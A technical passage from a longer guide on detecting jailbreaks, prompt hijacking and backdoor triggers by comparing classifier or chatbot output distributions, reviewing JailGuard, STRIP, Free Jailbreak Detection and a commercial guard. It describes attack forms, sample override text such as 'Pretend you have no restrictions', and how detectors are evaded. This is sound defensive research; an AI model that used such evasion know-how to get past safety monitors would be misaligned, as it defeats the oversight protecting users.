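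Reasoning before the verdict makes a classifier's probabilities more extreme. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to classify text as safe or unsafe. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model detected 40.0% of unsafe inputs without reasoning but only 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. During another model's reasoning about a harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%.

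Na found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. With scores like these, nearly every comparison gives a divergence close to zero or to its maximum. Rounding may have produced some of these scores, because Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format.

### Rounding in 16-bit formats

Developers often run language models in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4% in bfloat16 and 0.05% in FP16. Bfloat16 can represent very small probabilities and keeps full precision down to 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸ (*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). FP16 has a much smaller range and rounds any probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero.

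Bfloat16 and FP16 both lose information near 1. Just below 1, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0039 apart, so any probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. In FP16, this happens above about 0.9998. If the operator then calculates the probability of "unsafe" as one minus the probability of "safe", the result is zero, and KL may be infinite.

Rounding also affects ordinary probabilities. In bfloat16, P becomes about (0.8984, 0.0500, 0.0500), which sums to 0.9985. The KL formula gives −0.0015 with this rounded version as the first argument and the exact P as the second, although the correct value is close to zero. The error is larger than the 0.0012 that results from moving one percentage point from "unsafe" to "safe". Renormalising the rounded probabilities removes most of the error.

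Rounding error is greater for larger logits. *FoAViS* (2026) gives the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers as 2^(e−7) for logits between 2^e and 2^(e+1), so logits between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125, and those between 128 and 256 to whole numbers. The language model in *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) had logits around 200, where rounding could make two answers tie or swap places. Changing one logit by 1 can turn probabilities of (0.50, 0.50) into (0.73, 0.27), a KL divergence of 0.12 from rounding alone.

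The safest method is to convert the logits to 32 bits before softmax and keep the logarithms of the probabilities. The function that does this is log-softmax:

ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

Subtracting the largest logit from all of them first prevents the exponentials from overflowing. If a_i and b_i are the logarithms of p_i and q_i, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ exp(a_i) (a_i − b_i)

This formula never takes the logarithm of a probability that has been rounded to zero, so it stays finite without a floor. An operator may still want a floor to limit the influence of rare labels.

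Different large logits can round to the same probability even in 32 bits. For example, the sigmoid function, which is softmax for two labels, rounds to 1 for both 18 and 20. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) argues that different 16-bit logits stay different if they are converted to 32 bits before the sigmoid, but this fails for logits this large. Log-softmax still distinguishes them, because the other label's log-probabilities are about −18 and −20.

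Very small KL divergences can lose precision to rounding because the formula adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where subtracting nearly equal probabilities loses precision, and avoids it by working from the differences between logits. For KL, the operator can add q_i − p_i to each term. These additions sum to zero, so they make every term nonnegative without changing the total. This correction matters mainly for detectors that treat an unusually low divergence as suspicious.

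Converting the final logits to 32 bits can't undo rounding inside the network. In *UltraBERT-JEV*, storing the model's weights in bfloat16 changed accuracy on one test by up to 8 percentage points, even with the final scores in 32 bits. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format moved logits by up to about one unit. Two implementations of the same attention calculation also agreed closely in 32 bits but not in bfloat16. An operator who changes the number format or the software should therefore recompute any stored reference distribution.

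### When only the top probabilities are available

Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens with their log probabilities. Suppose a guard model's first token has these probabilities for a prompt and an altered copy:

| | safe | unsafe | Safe | The | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | not listed | 0.04 |
| Altered copy | 0.50 | 0.15 | not listed | 0.30 | 0.05 |

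The operator can keep the tokens that appear in both lists and merge everything else into one label, "other". The distributions become (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.15, 0.35), and KL with the prompt first is 0.168.

Merging labels can't increase KL, so 0.168 is a lower bound on the divergence over the full vocabulary. The same holds for JS, which is an average of two KL divergences. It also holds for BD, because √((p₁ + p₂)(q₁ + q₂)) is at least √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂), so merging never lowers BC and therefore never raises BD. If the lower bound exceeds the threshold, the operator can flag the input without knowing the missing probabilities. If it doesn't, the true divergence may still exceed the threshold.

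The size of the unlisted share can tighten the bound. In the prompt's output, "The" can't have a probability above 0.04. If we keep "The" as a separate label and choose the probability within that limit that minimizes KL, the lower bound rises to 0.223.

Replacing missing probabilities with a floor is a poor alternative. If the operator gave "Safe" a probability of 10⁻⁶ in the altered copy, that token would contribute 0.06 × ln(60,000), or 0.66, to KL. But its real probability could be as high as 0.05, in which case it would contribute only 0.01.

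Dropping the missing tokens and renormalising the rest doesn't give a lower bound either. If the full distributions are (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.90), KL is 0.176. Without the last token, they become (0.10, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.10), and KL is 1.758, ten times as high. Renormalising over a guard model's label tokens can inflate KL in the same way when those tokens have little probability, which is another reason to log the non-label probability.

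### Estimating the distribution from repeated answers

If an interface returns no probabilities, the operator can submit the same input n times and count the answers. The interface has to sample at temperature 1, since other temperatures change how often each answer appears. Even if two inputs have the same output distribution, their counts will differ by chance, and the estimated divergence will be above zero.

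For two equal distributions, the difference d_i between the estimated probabilities of a label has an average square of 2p_i(1 − p_i)/n. Dividing by p_i and summing over K labels gives an average χ² of 2(K − 1)/n. For small changes, JS and BD are about an eighth of χ², so

average JS or BD ≈ (K − 1) / (4n)

With three labels and 20 answers per input, this average is 0.025, which exceeds Case B's JS of 0.018. Two identical output distributions would therefore look more different, on average, than the two in Case B really are. Reducing the average to 0.0018, a tenth of Case B's JS, would take about 280 answers per input. If the operator knows one of the two distributions exactly, the average halves.

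Subtracting (K − 1)/(4n) from each score corrects the average but not the variation. With three labels and 20 answers, about one in twenty comparisons of identical distributions would give a JS above 0.075, nearly as high as Case A's 0.078.

The approximation fails when the expected count of any label, np_i, is only a few. For P, the expected counts of "controversial" and "unsafe" in 20 answers are both 1, and the exact average JS between two samples is 0.029, while the approximation gives 0.025. For two samples from the Case B reference, the exact average is 0.015, because "unsafe" almost never occurs, leaving effectively two labels.

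KL is often infinite with small samples, because a label may appear in the first sample but not the second. This happens in 41% of comparisons between two samples of 20 from P. A floor makes the score finite, but a sample this small doesn't justify a very low floor. About 36% of samples of 20 from P contain no "unsafe" answer, so we can't tell from a count of zero whether the probability is 0.05 or one in a million.

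## Flagging inputs whose output changes too much

An attacker who wants a classifier to output "safe" can try many versions of an input and keep one that works. An input found this way may work only in its exact form, so a small edit could break it. The argument for flagging large changes has three premises:

- Attackers tune an attack to the exact wording of a prompt or the exact pixels of an image.
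- A small, harmless alteration breaks the attack and changes the output a lot.
- The same alteration hardly changes the output for a benign input.

If all three are true, a large divergence between the outputs for the original and the altered copy signals an attack. (Some detectors assume the reverse, that an attack's output changes unusually little.)

Suppose a guard model gives an attack the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) for "safe" and "unsafe" and gives an edited copy (0.30, 0.70). An ordinary prompt also gets (0.99, 0.01), but its edited copy gets (0.97, 0.03). JS is 0.317 for the attack and 0.003 for the ordinary prompt, BD is 0.464 and 0.003, and KL with the original output first is 1.140 and 0.009. Each measure is more than 100 times as high for the attack, so the operator could use any of them, and the choice matters much less here than whether the premises are true.

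The assumption that editing a benign input changes the output only slightly is doubtful for guard models. The jumps that Lek and colleagues found suggest that deleting a short suspicious phrase from a harmless prompt can change the output as much as disrupting an attack would.

### Image and audio classifiers

Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. MagNet, a detector from 2017, tries to undo these changes with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Meng trained the autoencoder only on normal images, so it reproduces them closely but tends to move a manipulated image towards them. MagNet then uses JS divergence to compare the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction.

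MagNet also measures how much reconstruction changes an image's pixels. This catches heavily manipulated images but is less effective on slightly manipulated ones. Meng added the JS detector because the classifier's outputs can differ a lot even when the image and its reconstruction look almost the same.

For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Meng set the thresholds using only normal images, allowing a false positive rate of 0.5% for the pixel detector and 1% for the JS detectors. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it. Otherwise, it gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original.

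An attack designed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner fooled the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier every time. With MagNet, the system rejected or correctly labelled 77.5% to 93.7% of the manipulated images, depending on how the attack limited its changes. MagNet also lowered accuracy on normal images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how many attacks the JS detectors caught. Some images passed every detector, but the reconstruction had removed the manipulation. Meng reports that the JS detector was more sensitive than the pixel detector to powerful attacks. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, the pixel detectors and the reconstruction worked well enough that Meng left out the JS detectors. MagNet did much worse against attackers who knew its parameters.

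Bahat and colleagues (2019) flipped the image and computed the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original and the flipped copy. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the output should change little unless the image is an attack or the classifier was already unsure. An alteration that is harmless for one task can change the correct answer in another. For example, a flipped "b" looks like a "d", and a flipped road sign may be unreadable.

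Feature Squeezing, another detector of manipulated images, uses the L1 distance (twice the total variation) instead of KL. The L1 distance needs no floor because it contains no logarithm or division. Like JS and BD, it ranks Case A above Case B, so it could miss an attack that affects only a rare label.

DistriBlock (2023) detects manipulated recordings in speech recognition by computing the KL and JS divergences between the output distributions at successive time steps. It needs no altered copy of the recording and no extra run of the recogniser. It relies on the outputs changing from step to step in an unusual way, not on the attack failing when the recording is edited. The same method would suit a streaming guard model such as Qwen3Guard-Stream.

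### How JailGuard compares a chatbot's answers

JailGuard applies the argument to prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, designed it to catch both jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, in which text planted in the input makes a chatbot do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The journal version appeared in 2025. JailGuard compares the answers of the chatbot under attack, not the outputs of a safety classifier. It works as follows:

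1. It makes eight altered copies of the prompt, called variants.
2. It sends each variant to the chatbot and collects the eight answers.
3. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, its response vector, by averaging the standard vectors that a language library provides for the words in the answer.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between every two response vectors. This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction.
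5. It arranges the similarities in a table with eight rows, one for each answer, and divides each row by its total so that the row sums to one.
6. It computes the KL divergence between every two rows, in both orders.
7. It flags the prompt if any of these divergences reaches 0.02, or 0.025 for a prompt with an image.

For example, suppose seven answers comply with a harmful request in the same words and one refuses. The compliant answers have a similarity of 1 with one another and 0.70 with the refusal. After rescaling, each compliant answer's row has seven entries of 0.130 and one of 0.091, and the refusal's row has seven of 0.119 and one of 0.169. KL is 0.026 with the compliant row first and 0.030 with the refusal row first, so JailGuard flags the prompt.

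If the similarity were 0.80 instead, the two values would be 0.010 and 0.012, and JailGuard would miss the attack. With seven identical answers and one different one, the similarity has to fall below about 0.75 before either value reaches 0.02. An even split between four answers that comply and four that refuse is easier to detect, because a similarity of 0.80 gives a KL of 0.025.

If all eight of JailGuard's edits to a jailbreak prompt stop it from working, the chatbot refuses every variant, so its answers are similar and their divergences are low. JailGuard therefore has a separate rule that flags a prompt whenever all eight answers contain refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". This rule also flags an innocent question if the chatbot mistakes it for a harmful one and refuses every variant.

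The rule is necessary because JailGuard compares the answers to the variants with one another but not with the answer to the original prompt. The rule doesn't help with hijacking attacks. Suppose a hidden instruction in a spam email makes a chatbot answer "not spam", and all eight edits break the instruction. The chatbot then correctly answers "spam" eight times, with no refusal phrase and no divergence, so JailGuard misses the attack. Including the answer to the original prompt in the comparison would reveal the change, but would require one more answer.

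Some variants probably leave the attack intact. The random edits change each character with probability 0.005, so a 500-character prompt gets 2.5 edits on average, and about 8% of its variants get none.

### Why the similarity rows are not predictions

Each rescaled row sums to one, so the KL formula works on it, but its entries aren't probabilities, because no one draws answers at random in proportion to their similarity to another answer. KL between two rows therefore lacks the meaning it has for output distributions, where it measures the average evidence per draw, so the only justification for a threshold of 0.02 nats is that it worked on the test data.

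The rows aren't always valid distributions either, because a cosine can be negative, which makes the logarithm in KL undefined. Negative cosines are probably rare, because averages over many ordinary words tend to point in similar directions.

The order of the arguments doesn't affect the result, because JailGuard computes KL in both orders for every pair of answers and flags the prompt if either value is high enough. This is equivalent to using the larger of the two KL values for each pair. With eight answers, JailGuard computes 56 divergences.

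Rescaling makes JailGuard more sensitive to answers that form distinct groups than to answers that all differ equally. If all eight answers have a similarity of 0.70 with one another, every pair of rows has a KL of 0.018 and JailGuard doesn't flag the prompt. Seven identical answers and one with a similarity of 0.70 to them give a KL of 0.030. This fits the reasoning behind JailGuard, because a jailbreak that sometimes fails should produce a group of compliant answers and a group of refusals.

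The threshold also depends on the number of variants. When only one answer is odd, with a similarity of 0.70 to the rest, the highest KL is 0.050 for four variants, 0.030 for eight and 0.009 for 32. With more variants, each row has more entries in common with the others, so one odd answer has less effect on any pair of rows.

JS or BD with a threshold of 0.005 would flag nearly the same prompts as KL with a threshold of 0.02. Every entry in the rows above is fairly close to one eighth, so the small-change approximation applies, and JS and BD are about a quarter of KL. For the seven compliant answers and one refusal, both are 0.007.

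Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler measure, the mean squared difference between the rows before rescaling, on 1,000 text inputs. Its accuracy averaged 78.2% across their individual methods of editing text, only 2.2 percentage points below the 80.4% for KL, but they found it more sensitive to the choice of threshold.

### How well JailGuard worked

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 inputs, with three benign inputs for every two attacks. The attacks were of 15 types, 12 using text alone and three using images. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded against the target chatbot, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for text and MiniGPT-4 for images.

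| | Accuracy | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.14% | 86% | 14% |
| Images | 82.90% | 88% | 21% |

A detector that never flagged anything would be 60% accurate on this data. The best competing method for text, a version of SmoothLLM, reached 74.33%. It also edits a prompt several times, but it looks for refusal phrases in the answers instead of comparing them.

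The accuracy figures are likely somewhat too high because the researchers measured accuracy on all of the data, after using 70% of it to choose the thresholds and the mix of edits. They also warn that JailGuard may do worse on new attacks. On the test data, 81% of the text prompts it flagged were attacks, but at the same error rates that share would fall to about 6% if only one prompt in 100 were an attack.

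Comparing the answers contributed a lot to JailGuard's success. When Zhang and colleagues kept its edited prompts but searched the answers for refusal phrases instead of comparing them, as SmoothLLM does, the share of attacks flagged fell from 86% to 42%. Many of the missed attacks were hijacking attacks. When an edit breaks a hijack, the model answers the user's question normally, so the answer contains no refusal phrase, but it still differs from the answers in which the hijack worked.

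The method of editing matters more than the formula for comparing the answers. These are the results for four single methods and for the default mix:

| Edit | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insert random punctuation | 66% | 8% |
| Insert "[Mask]", mostly in sentences with many repeated words | 79% | 12% |
| Translate into a random language and back | 83% | 21% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 79% | 28% |
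| Default mix of the first three | 86% | 14% |

Inserting punctuation preserves a prompt's meaning, so it rarely disturbs benign prompts. But it did badly against long jailbreaks based on a story or role, such as a chatbot character with no morals. These jailbreaks don't depend on exact characters, which contradicts the premise that attackers tune them to an exact wording. Translation and synonym replacement broke more of these jailbreaks but also changed the meaning of harmless prompts, so flagging more attacks tends to mean flagging more benign prompts.

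JailGuard inserts text at five times the normal rate in the three sentences whose words are most frequent in the prompt, because role-playing jailbreaks often repeat a character's name or rules. In one such prompt, the character's name appears 19 times. This targeting raised accuracy to 84.73%, from 81.31% when the same text was inserted at random.

The default mix gave the best overall results, but mixing edits also causes errors. For some benign prompts, each method alone produces consistent answers, but the answers differ between methods. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy on text would have been 95.89% if JailGuard had avoided every error that at least one of its three methods avoids on its own. This is an unrealistic upper bound because no one can tell in advance which method will be right.

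Making more variants raises the share of attacks flagged, from 66% with two variants to 100% with 32 in a test on 1,000 text inputs. But for most methods, accuracy peaked at six to 14 variants and then fell. Two variants give two divergences and 32 give 992, so a benign prompt has many more chances to produce a high one. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the chatbot usually gave the same sentence. With enough variants, it also gave a few correct answers in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11.

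Checking one prompt with eight variants uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. It takes one to two seconds if the chatbot answers all the variants in parallel. Running a small guard model on eight variants would probably cost much less, because it outputs only a label for each.

### Three documented failures

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) tested JailGuard on two newer chatbots that accept images. Its AUROC was 0.778 on LLaVA and 0.440 on Qwen2.5-VL, which is worse than guessing. On Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged 64% of attacks and 52% of benign inputs at the threshold they used.

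Hua and colleagues compared JailGuard with their own detector and say their JailGuard setup may not have been optimal. They used its original thresholds and mix of edits, although Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning these for each chatbot. The edits might explain JailGuard's low AUROC, but the thresholds can't, because AUROC doesn't depend on them. Hua and colleagues' description of the setup also doesn't mention the rule for prompts whose variants all produce refusals. Without that rule, JailGuard would miss attacks that the chatbot always refuses. Hua and colleagues note that such cases may have made JailGuard look worse than it is.

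They also give an example of each of three kinds of failure.

One attack prompt asked for ways to predict people's personalities from their faces. Contrary to the argument's second premise, the edits didn't break the attack. The chatbot complied with all three variants shown, and its answers discussed the same subject, so the divergence was low and JailGuard missed the attack.

If an attack still works after the prompt is edited, no other divergence would detect it, because the answers hardly differ. Stronger edits might break the attack, but they would also disturb a larger number of benign prompts. Running a safety classifier on the answers could catch the harmful content directly. But if the attack targets the classifier and is misclassified after every edit, comparing the classifier's outputs will not reveal it either.

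Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own tests, where JailGuard missed prompts near the boundary of what the chatbot would refuse, such as a request for help with a story in which a character carries valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The chatbot treats such a prompt as an ordinary question, so small edits to the prompt barely change its answer.

A long shared opening can hide the difference between a harmless answer and a harmful one. Another attack told the chatbot to begin with a moralising refusal, then start a new paragraph and ignore its rules. One answer contained only the refusal, while a second began with much the same refusal but went on to give harmful advice. The shared opening dominated both response vectors, so the divergence was low.

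Averaging the word vectors hides the difference between the answers before JailGuard computes the divergence. Suppose the first answer is a refusal, and the second contains the same refusal followed by an equally long harmful passage. If the average vectors of the refusal and the harmful passage have the same magnitude and a cosine similarity of c, the similarity between the two answers is √((1 + c)/2). For c = 0.60, this is 0.89, well above the 0.75 at which one odd answer among eight triggers a flag. The similarity between the refusal and the harmful passage would have to fall below about 0.12 for a flag.

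Switching from KL to JS or BD can't recover the information lost in the averaging. Comparing the answers paragraph by paragraph might, because the harmful passage would get its own vector. An operator could also run a safety classifier on each answer and compare its output distributions. A classifier that processes the whole answer should label the refusal safe and the longer answer unsafe, so the divergence would be high under all three measures.

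JailGuard can wrongly flag a harmless input when the chatbot's answers to it vary. In one case, a user asked a chatbot to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to check that a visitor is human. The chatbot read the letters differently each time, although the digits stayed the same. Because the answers were short, a few different letters changed the response vectors a lot, and JailGuard flagged the request. Hua and colleagues also found that rotating photographs, one of the edits JailGuard uses on images, often changed the chatbot's answers to harmless questions.

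Open-ended questions cause the same problem in text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user asking for names for a friendly Telegram group. The chatbot can suggest completely different names each time, and none of them is wrong.

Another divergence could help a little here if the operator also stopped flagging prompts because of a single pair. The JS divergence of all eight rows gives less weight to one odd answer than the highest pairwise KL does. With a similarity of 0.70 between groups, the highest KL is 0.030 for one odd answer among eight and 0.063 for an even split. The JS of the eight rows is 0.003 and 0.016 in the same two cases. A JS threshold between these two values would ignore a single odd answer and still flag an even split. But it would also miss an attack that only one of the eight edits had broken, which Zhang and colleagues designed JailGuard to catch.

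A better remedy is for the operator to submit the original prompt eight times as well, and flag it only if the answers to the edited copies vary noticeably more than the answers to the original. The blurry CAPTCHA and the request for group names would have high divergences both with and without edits. This doubles the number of answers required, and it works only if the chatbot samples its answers, since otherwise it would usually give the same answer to the original every time.

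Comparing the outputs of a safety classifier would avoid many of these false alarms without the extra answers. The three readings of the CAPTCHA differ as text, but a classifier should give them all nearly the same high probability of being safe.

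## Flagging inputs whose output changes too little

An attack that survives every edit gives a low divergence, so a detector that flags large changes misses it. The opposite argument treats the low divergence itself as the warning. It has two premises:

- Some attacks dominate the model, so the output depends on the attack and hardly at all on the rest of the input.
- An alteration that leaves the attack in control changes the output for a benign input a lot.

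If both premises are true, the operator can alter the input, compare the two outputs and flag the input when the divergence is below a threshold. The second premise is harder to satisfy for a safety classifier. In the last section's example, editing an ordinary prompt moved the output only from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.97, 0.03), and most harmless edits to harmless prompts probably change it about as little.

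### Backdoor triggers in image classifiers

The argument works well against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, so that any input containing a certain pattern, the trigger, gets the label the attacker wants. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, detect images that contain a trigger as follows:

1. They blend the incoming image with each of 100 clean images chosen at random.
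2. They run the classifier on every blend and compute the entropy of each output.
3. They average the entropies and flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, an attacker added a small square to 600 training images of handwritten digits and labelled them all "7". The classifier's prediction varied when the researchers blended a clean 8 with other digits, but it was always "7" when the 8 had the square in its corner.

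The score measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, not how much the blends' outputs differ, so it is not a divergence. If the classifier were certain that one blend was a 3 and another a 5, both entropies would be zero and the image would look like an attack, although the JS divergence between the two outputs would be at its maximum. Blending two images usually leaves the classifier unsure. For clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the average entropy was about 1 bit (0.7 nats).

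Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. They fitted a normal distribution to the images' scores and chose the value that 1% of the scores should fall below. At that threshold, the method missed none of the triggered images in CIFAR-10 or in a set of traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger. Ten blends per image were enough for the traffic signs, and checking an image took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds to classify it.

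STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image, but an attacker can train one that works only on some classes, such as aeroplanes and cats but not ships. In a test of such a backdoor, clean and triggered images still had different entropies, but Gao and colleagues concluded that an operator with no triggered examples probably couldn't detect it. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a later attack in which 20 images had nearly the same entropies with the trigger as without it, and STRIP flagged none of them.

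For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, since this usually leaves the trigger intact. This might work for a classifier that sorts articles by topic, because replacing enough words changes the topic. It is less promising for a safety classifier, because a safe input, such as a question about gardening, usually stays safe when some of its words change, so the output is stable even without a trigger.

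### Confidence in the first token

Free Jailbreak Detection, introduced in the section on KL divergence, relies on a similar argument about chatbots. It adds an instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" to the input, applies a temperature, and flags the input if confidence in the first output token is low.

Chen and colleagues argue that a jailbreak takes up most of the chatbot's attention, so the instruction has little effect. A benign prompt leaves more attention for the instruction, which makes the chatbot more confident about how to begin its answer. They estimated that the instruction contributed more to Vicuna 7B's first token when the prompt was benign.

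However, the detector runs the chatbot only once, with the instruction, and looks at the confidence. There is no second output from which to compute a divergence, so the detector doesn't measure how much the instruction changes the output. Using a single run also adds little time. On one set of benign prompts, the method raised the running time from 394 to 396 seconds, while SmoothLLM, which edits each prompt ten times, took 1,568 seconds.

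These are the AUROCs for AutoDAN jailbreaks with and without the two parts of the method:

| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| Temperature only | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
| Instruction only | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| Both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

The instruction accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the AUROC on Vicuna 7B is far below 0.5, which means the signal was reversed. The chatbot was usually more confident about its first token for a jailbreak than for a benign prompt. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a particular harmful answer likely, and the example Chen and colleagues print includes an instruction to begin with "Sure, here is how to". Dictating the opening words probably makes the first token nearly certain.

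Reversing the rule on Vicuna 7B, so that high confidence is suspicious, would turn 0.171 into 0.829. That is better than the 0.796 of the full method and needs no instruction. But the operator would have to know which attack to expect, because the direction depends on the attack as well as the chatbot. On the larger Vicuna 13B, Chen and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Attack | Temperature only | With the instruction |
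|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Cipher (requests written in code) | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| GCG (strings of seemingly random characters) | 0.520 | 0.783 |
| AdvPrompter (readable text from another model) | 0.902 | 0.722 |

A rule that treated high confidence as suspicious would catch almost all the AutoDAN prompts and almost none of the AdvPrompter ones. The instruction's main benefit is that it makes the direction consistent, but it lowers the AUROC for AdvPrompter. It can also lower the AUROC for AutoDAN, which fell from 0.771 to 0.747 on Guanaco 13B when the researchers added the instruction.

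The AUROCs also correspond to fairly high error rates. At the thresholds Chen and colleagues used for AutoDAN, the full method flagged 93% of jailbreaks and 13% of benign prompts on Llama 2 7B. On Vicuna 7B, it flagged 68% of jailbreaks and 23% of benign prompts.

An attacker who knows both the chatbot and the detector can defeat the detector. Chen and colleagues searched for character strings that worked on Vicuna 7B with the instruction in place, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. Strings they tuned on other chatbots were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.89 and 0.90.

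### A commercial guard that flags low divergence

OxideShield's *JailbreakDetectionGuard* is a paid component for applications built on language models. It applies the stability argument directly, with a divergence, and offers all three measures. According to its documentation, the guard works as follows:

1. It runs a classifier on the user's text to get a distribution P.
2. It adds "Sure, here is", "Of course! Here's" or "Absolutely," to the front of the text and runs the classifier again, which gives a distribution Q for each prefix.
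3. It computes KL(P‖Q) for each prefix and averages the three values.
4. If the average is below 0.05, it reports a jailbreak and, by default, blocks the text.

The reasoning is that a successful jailbreak has already put the chatbot into an "affirmative mode", so adding an affirmative prefix changes its output little, while adding one to a benign prompt changes the output a lot. OxideShield presents the guard as an adaptation of Free Jailbreak Detection, although it credits the paper to "Vetter et al." instead of Chen and colleagues. The adaptation changes three things.

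This method uses divergence instead of confidence. Chen and colleagues' results are for confidence, so they don't show how well a threshold on divergence would work.

The prefixes also have a different purpose. Chen and colleagues call their instruction affirmative because it affirms that the chatbot is a good assistant, whereas "Sure, here is" is the beginning of an answer. The guard puts this phrase before the user's words, not at the start of the chatbot's reply. This produces text that would be odd for a user to write, such as "Sure, here is Pretend you have no restrictions".

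The most important change in OxideShield is that a separate classifier replaces the chatbot. The stated reason is that this works without access to the chatbot's logits. But a jailbreak that puts a chatbot into an affirmative mode doesn't do the same to a classifier, which only labels text and never has to decide whether to comply. There is no obvious reason why a polite opening should change the classifier's label more for benign text than for a jailbreak.

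### What the stated rule does to benign text

Another OxideShield component, *MLClassifierGuard*, has the labels "safe", "injection", "jailbreak" and "leak". In one of its examples, the question "Can you explain how machine learning classification works?" scores high on "safe" and low on the other labels. Suppose a classifier with these labels gives the question (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and adding "Sure, here is" changes this to (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01). KL(P‖Q) is then 0.006. If the other two prefixes have a similar effect, the average is far below 0.05 and the rule blocks the question. If the prefixes change nothing, the divergence is zero, the most suspicious score possible.

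A benign text avoids being flagged only if the classifier rates it noticeably less safe when the prefix is added. With two labels and an original output of (0.99, 0.01), each prefix would have to raise the probability of "unsafe" from 1% to about 8% for the average divergence to reach 0.05. Few classifiers are likely to change their output this much when "Absolutely," is added, and an operator wouldn't want one that did.

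The rule also lets through some attacks that it should catch:

| Text | P | Q | KL(P‖Q) | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.003 | Block |
| Obvious attack | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.98) | 0 | Block |
| Borderline attack | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.081 | Allow |
| Attack that the prefix breaks | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.963 | Allow |

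For simplicity, the table assumes that all three prefixes have the same effect. In the last row, the attacker has tuned the text to look safe, and the prefix reveals that it is unsafe. A detector that flags large changes would catch this attack, but the guard classifies text with a large change as benign.

The `KeywordClassifier` in OxideShield's sample code could make this problem worse. If it looks for suspicious words, as its name suggests, and the prefixes contain none, adding a prefix may never change its output. The divergence would then always be zero, and the guard would block every text.

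The diagram, the explanation and the table of settings all give the rule in the same direction, so it is not a misprint. The tuning advice, to use a threshold of 0.01 for fewer false positives and 0.1 to catch more jailbreaks, is consistent with that direction. The code may contain a further condition, for example that the classifier must also score the text as suspicious. That would keep the ordinary question in the table from being flagged, but the divergence would then add little, because the classifier's score would already decide most cases.

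The public code doesn't settle this. OxideShield (2026) released version 0.1.6 of its free package in February but keeps licensed guards in a separate package. Its published component list for the free package doesn't include `JailbreakDetectionGuard`.

OxideShield's benchmark pages don't include an evaluation of the guard either. OxideShield's *Benchmarks* gives a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 3.2% for the product, without naming this guard. A system that included a guard following the stated rule could hardly have so few false positives. OxideShield's *Red Team Benchmarks* recommends two other guards for jailbreaks and advises customers to run their own tests. A customer can check the rule in a few minutes by submitting 100 ordinary questions and counting how many the guard blocks.

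### Alterations that should change the label

The stability argument could still work for a safety classifier if the alteration should change the label. It should in STRIP, where blending an 8 with a 3 makes "8" a doubtful answer. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to append a plainly harmful request to the prompt. The combined text is unsafe whatever the prompt says, so the output for a benign prompt should move from, say, (0.99, 0.01) to (0.05, 0.95), a JS divergence of 0.565. If the prompt contains a trigger or an instruction that makes the classifier answer "safe" to everything, the output should stay near (0.99, 0.01), with a JS divergence close to zero.

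This test is useful only for prompts that the classifier labels safe, since an unsafe prompt stays unsafe after the request is added and would also have a low divergence. The added request has to be one that the classifier almost never misses, because every miss on a benign prompt is a false positive. Long prompts may also cause false positives if the classifier gives less weight to a short addition at the end.

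The test would catch only attacks that control the classifier's answer to the whole text. A jailbreak that disguises its own request as a story would probably leave the added request visible. The output would then change as it does for a benign prompt, and the detector would miss the attack.

### Measuring near-equality

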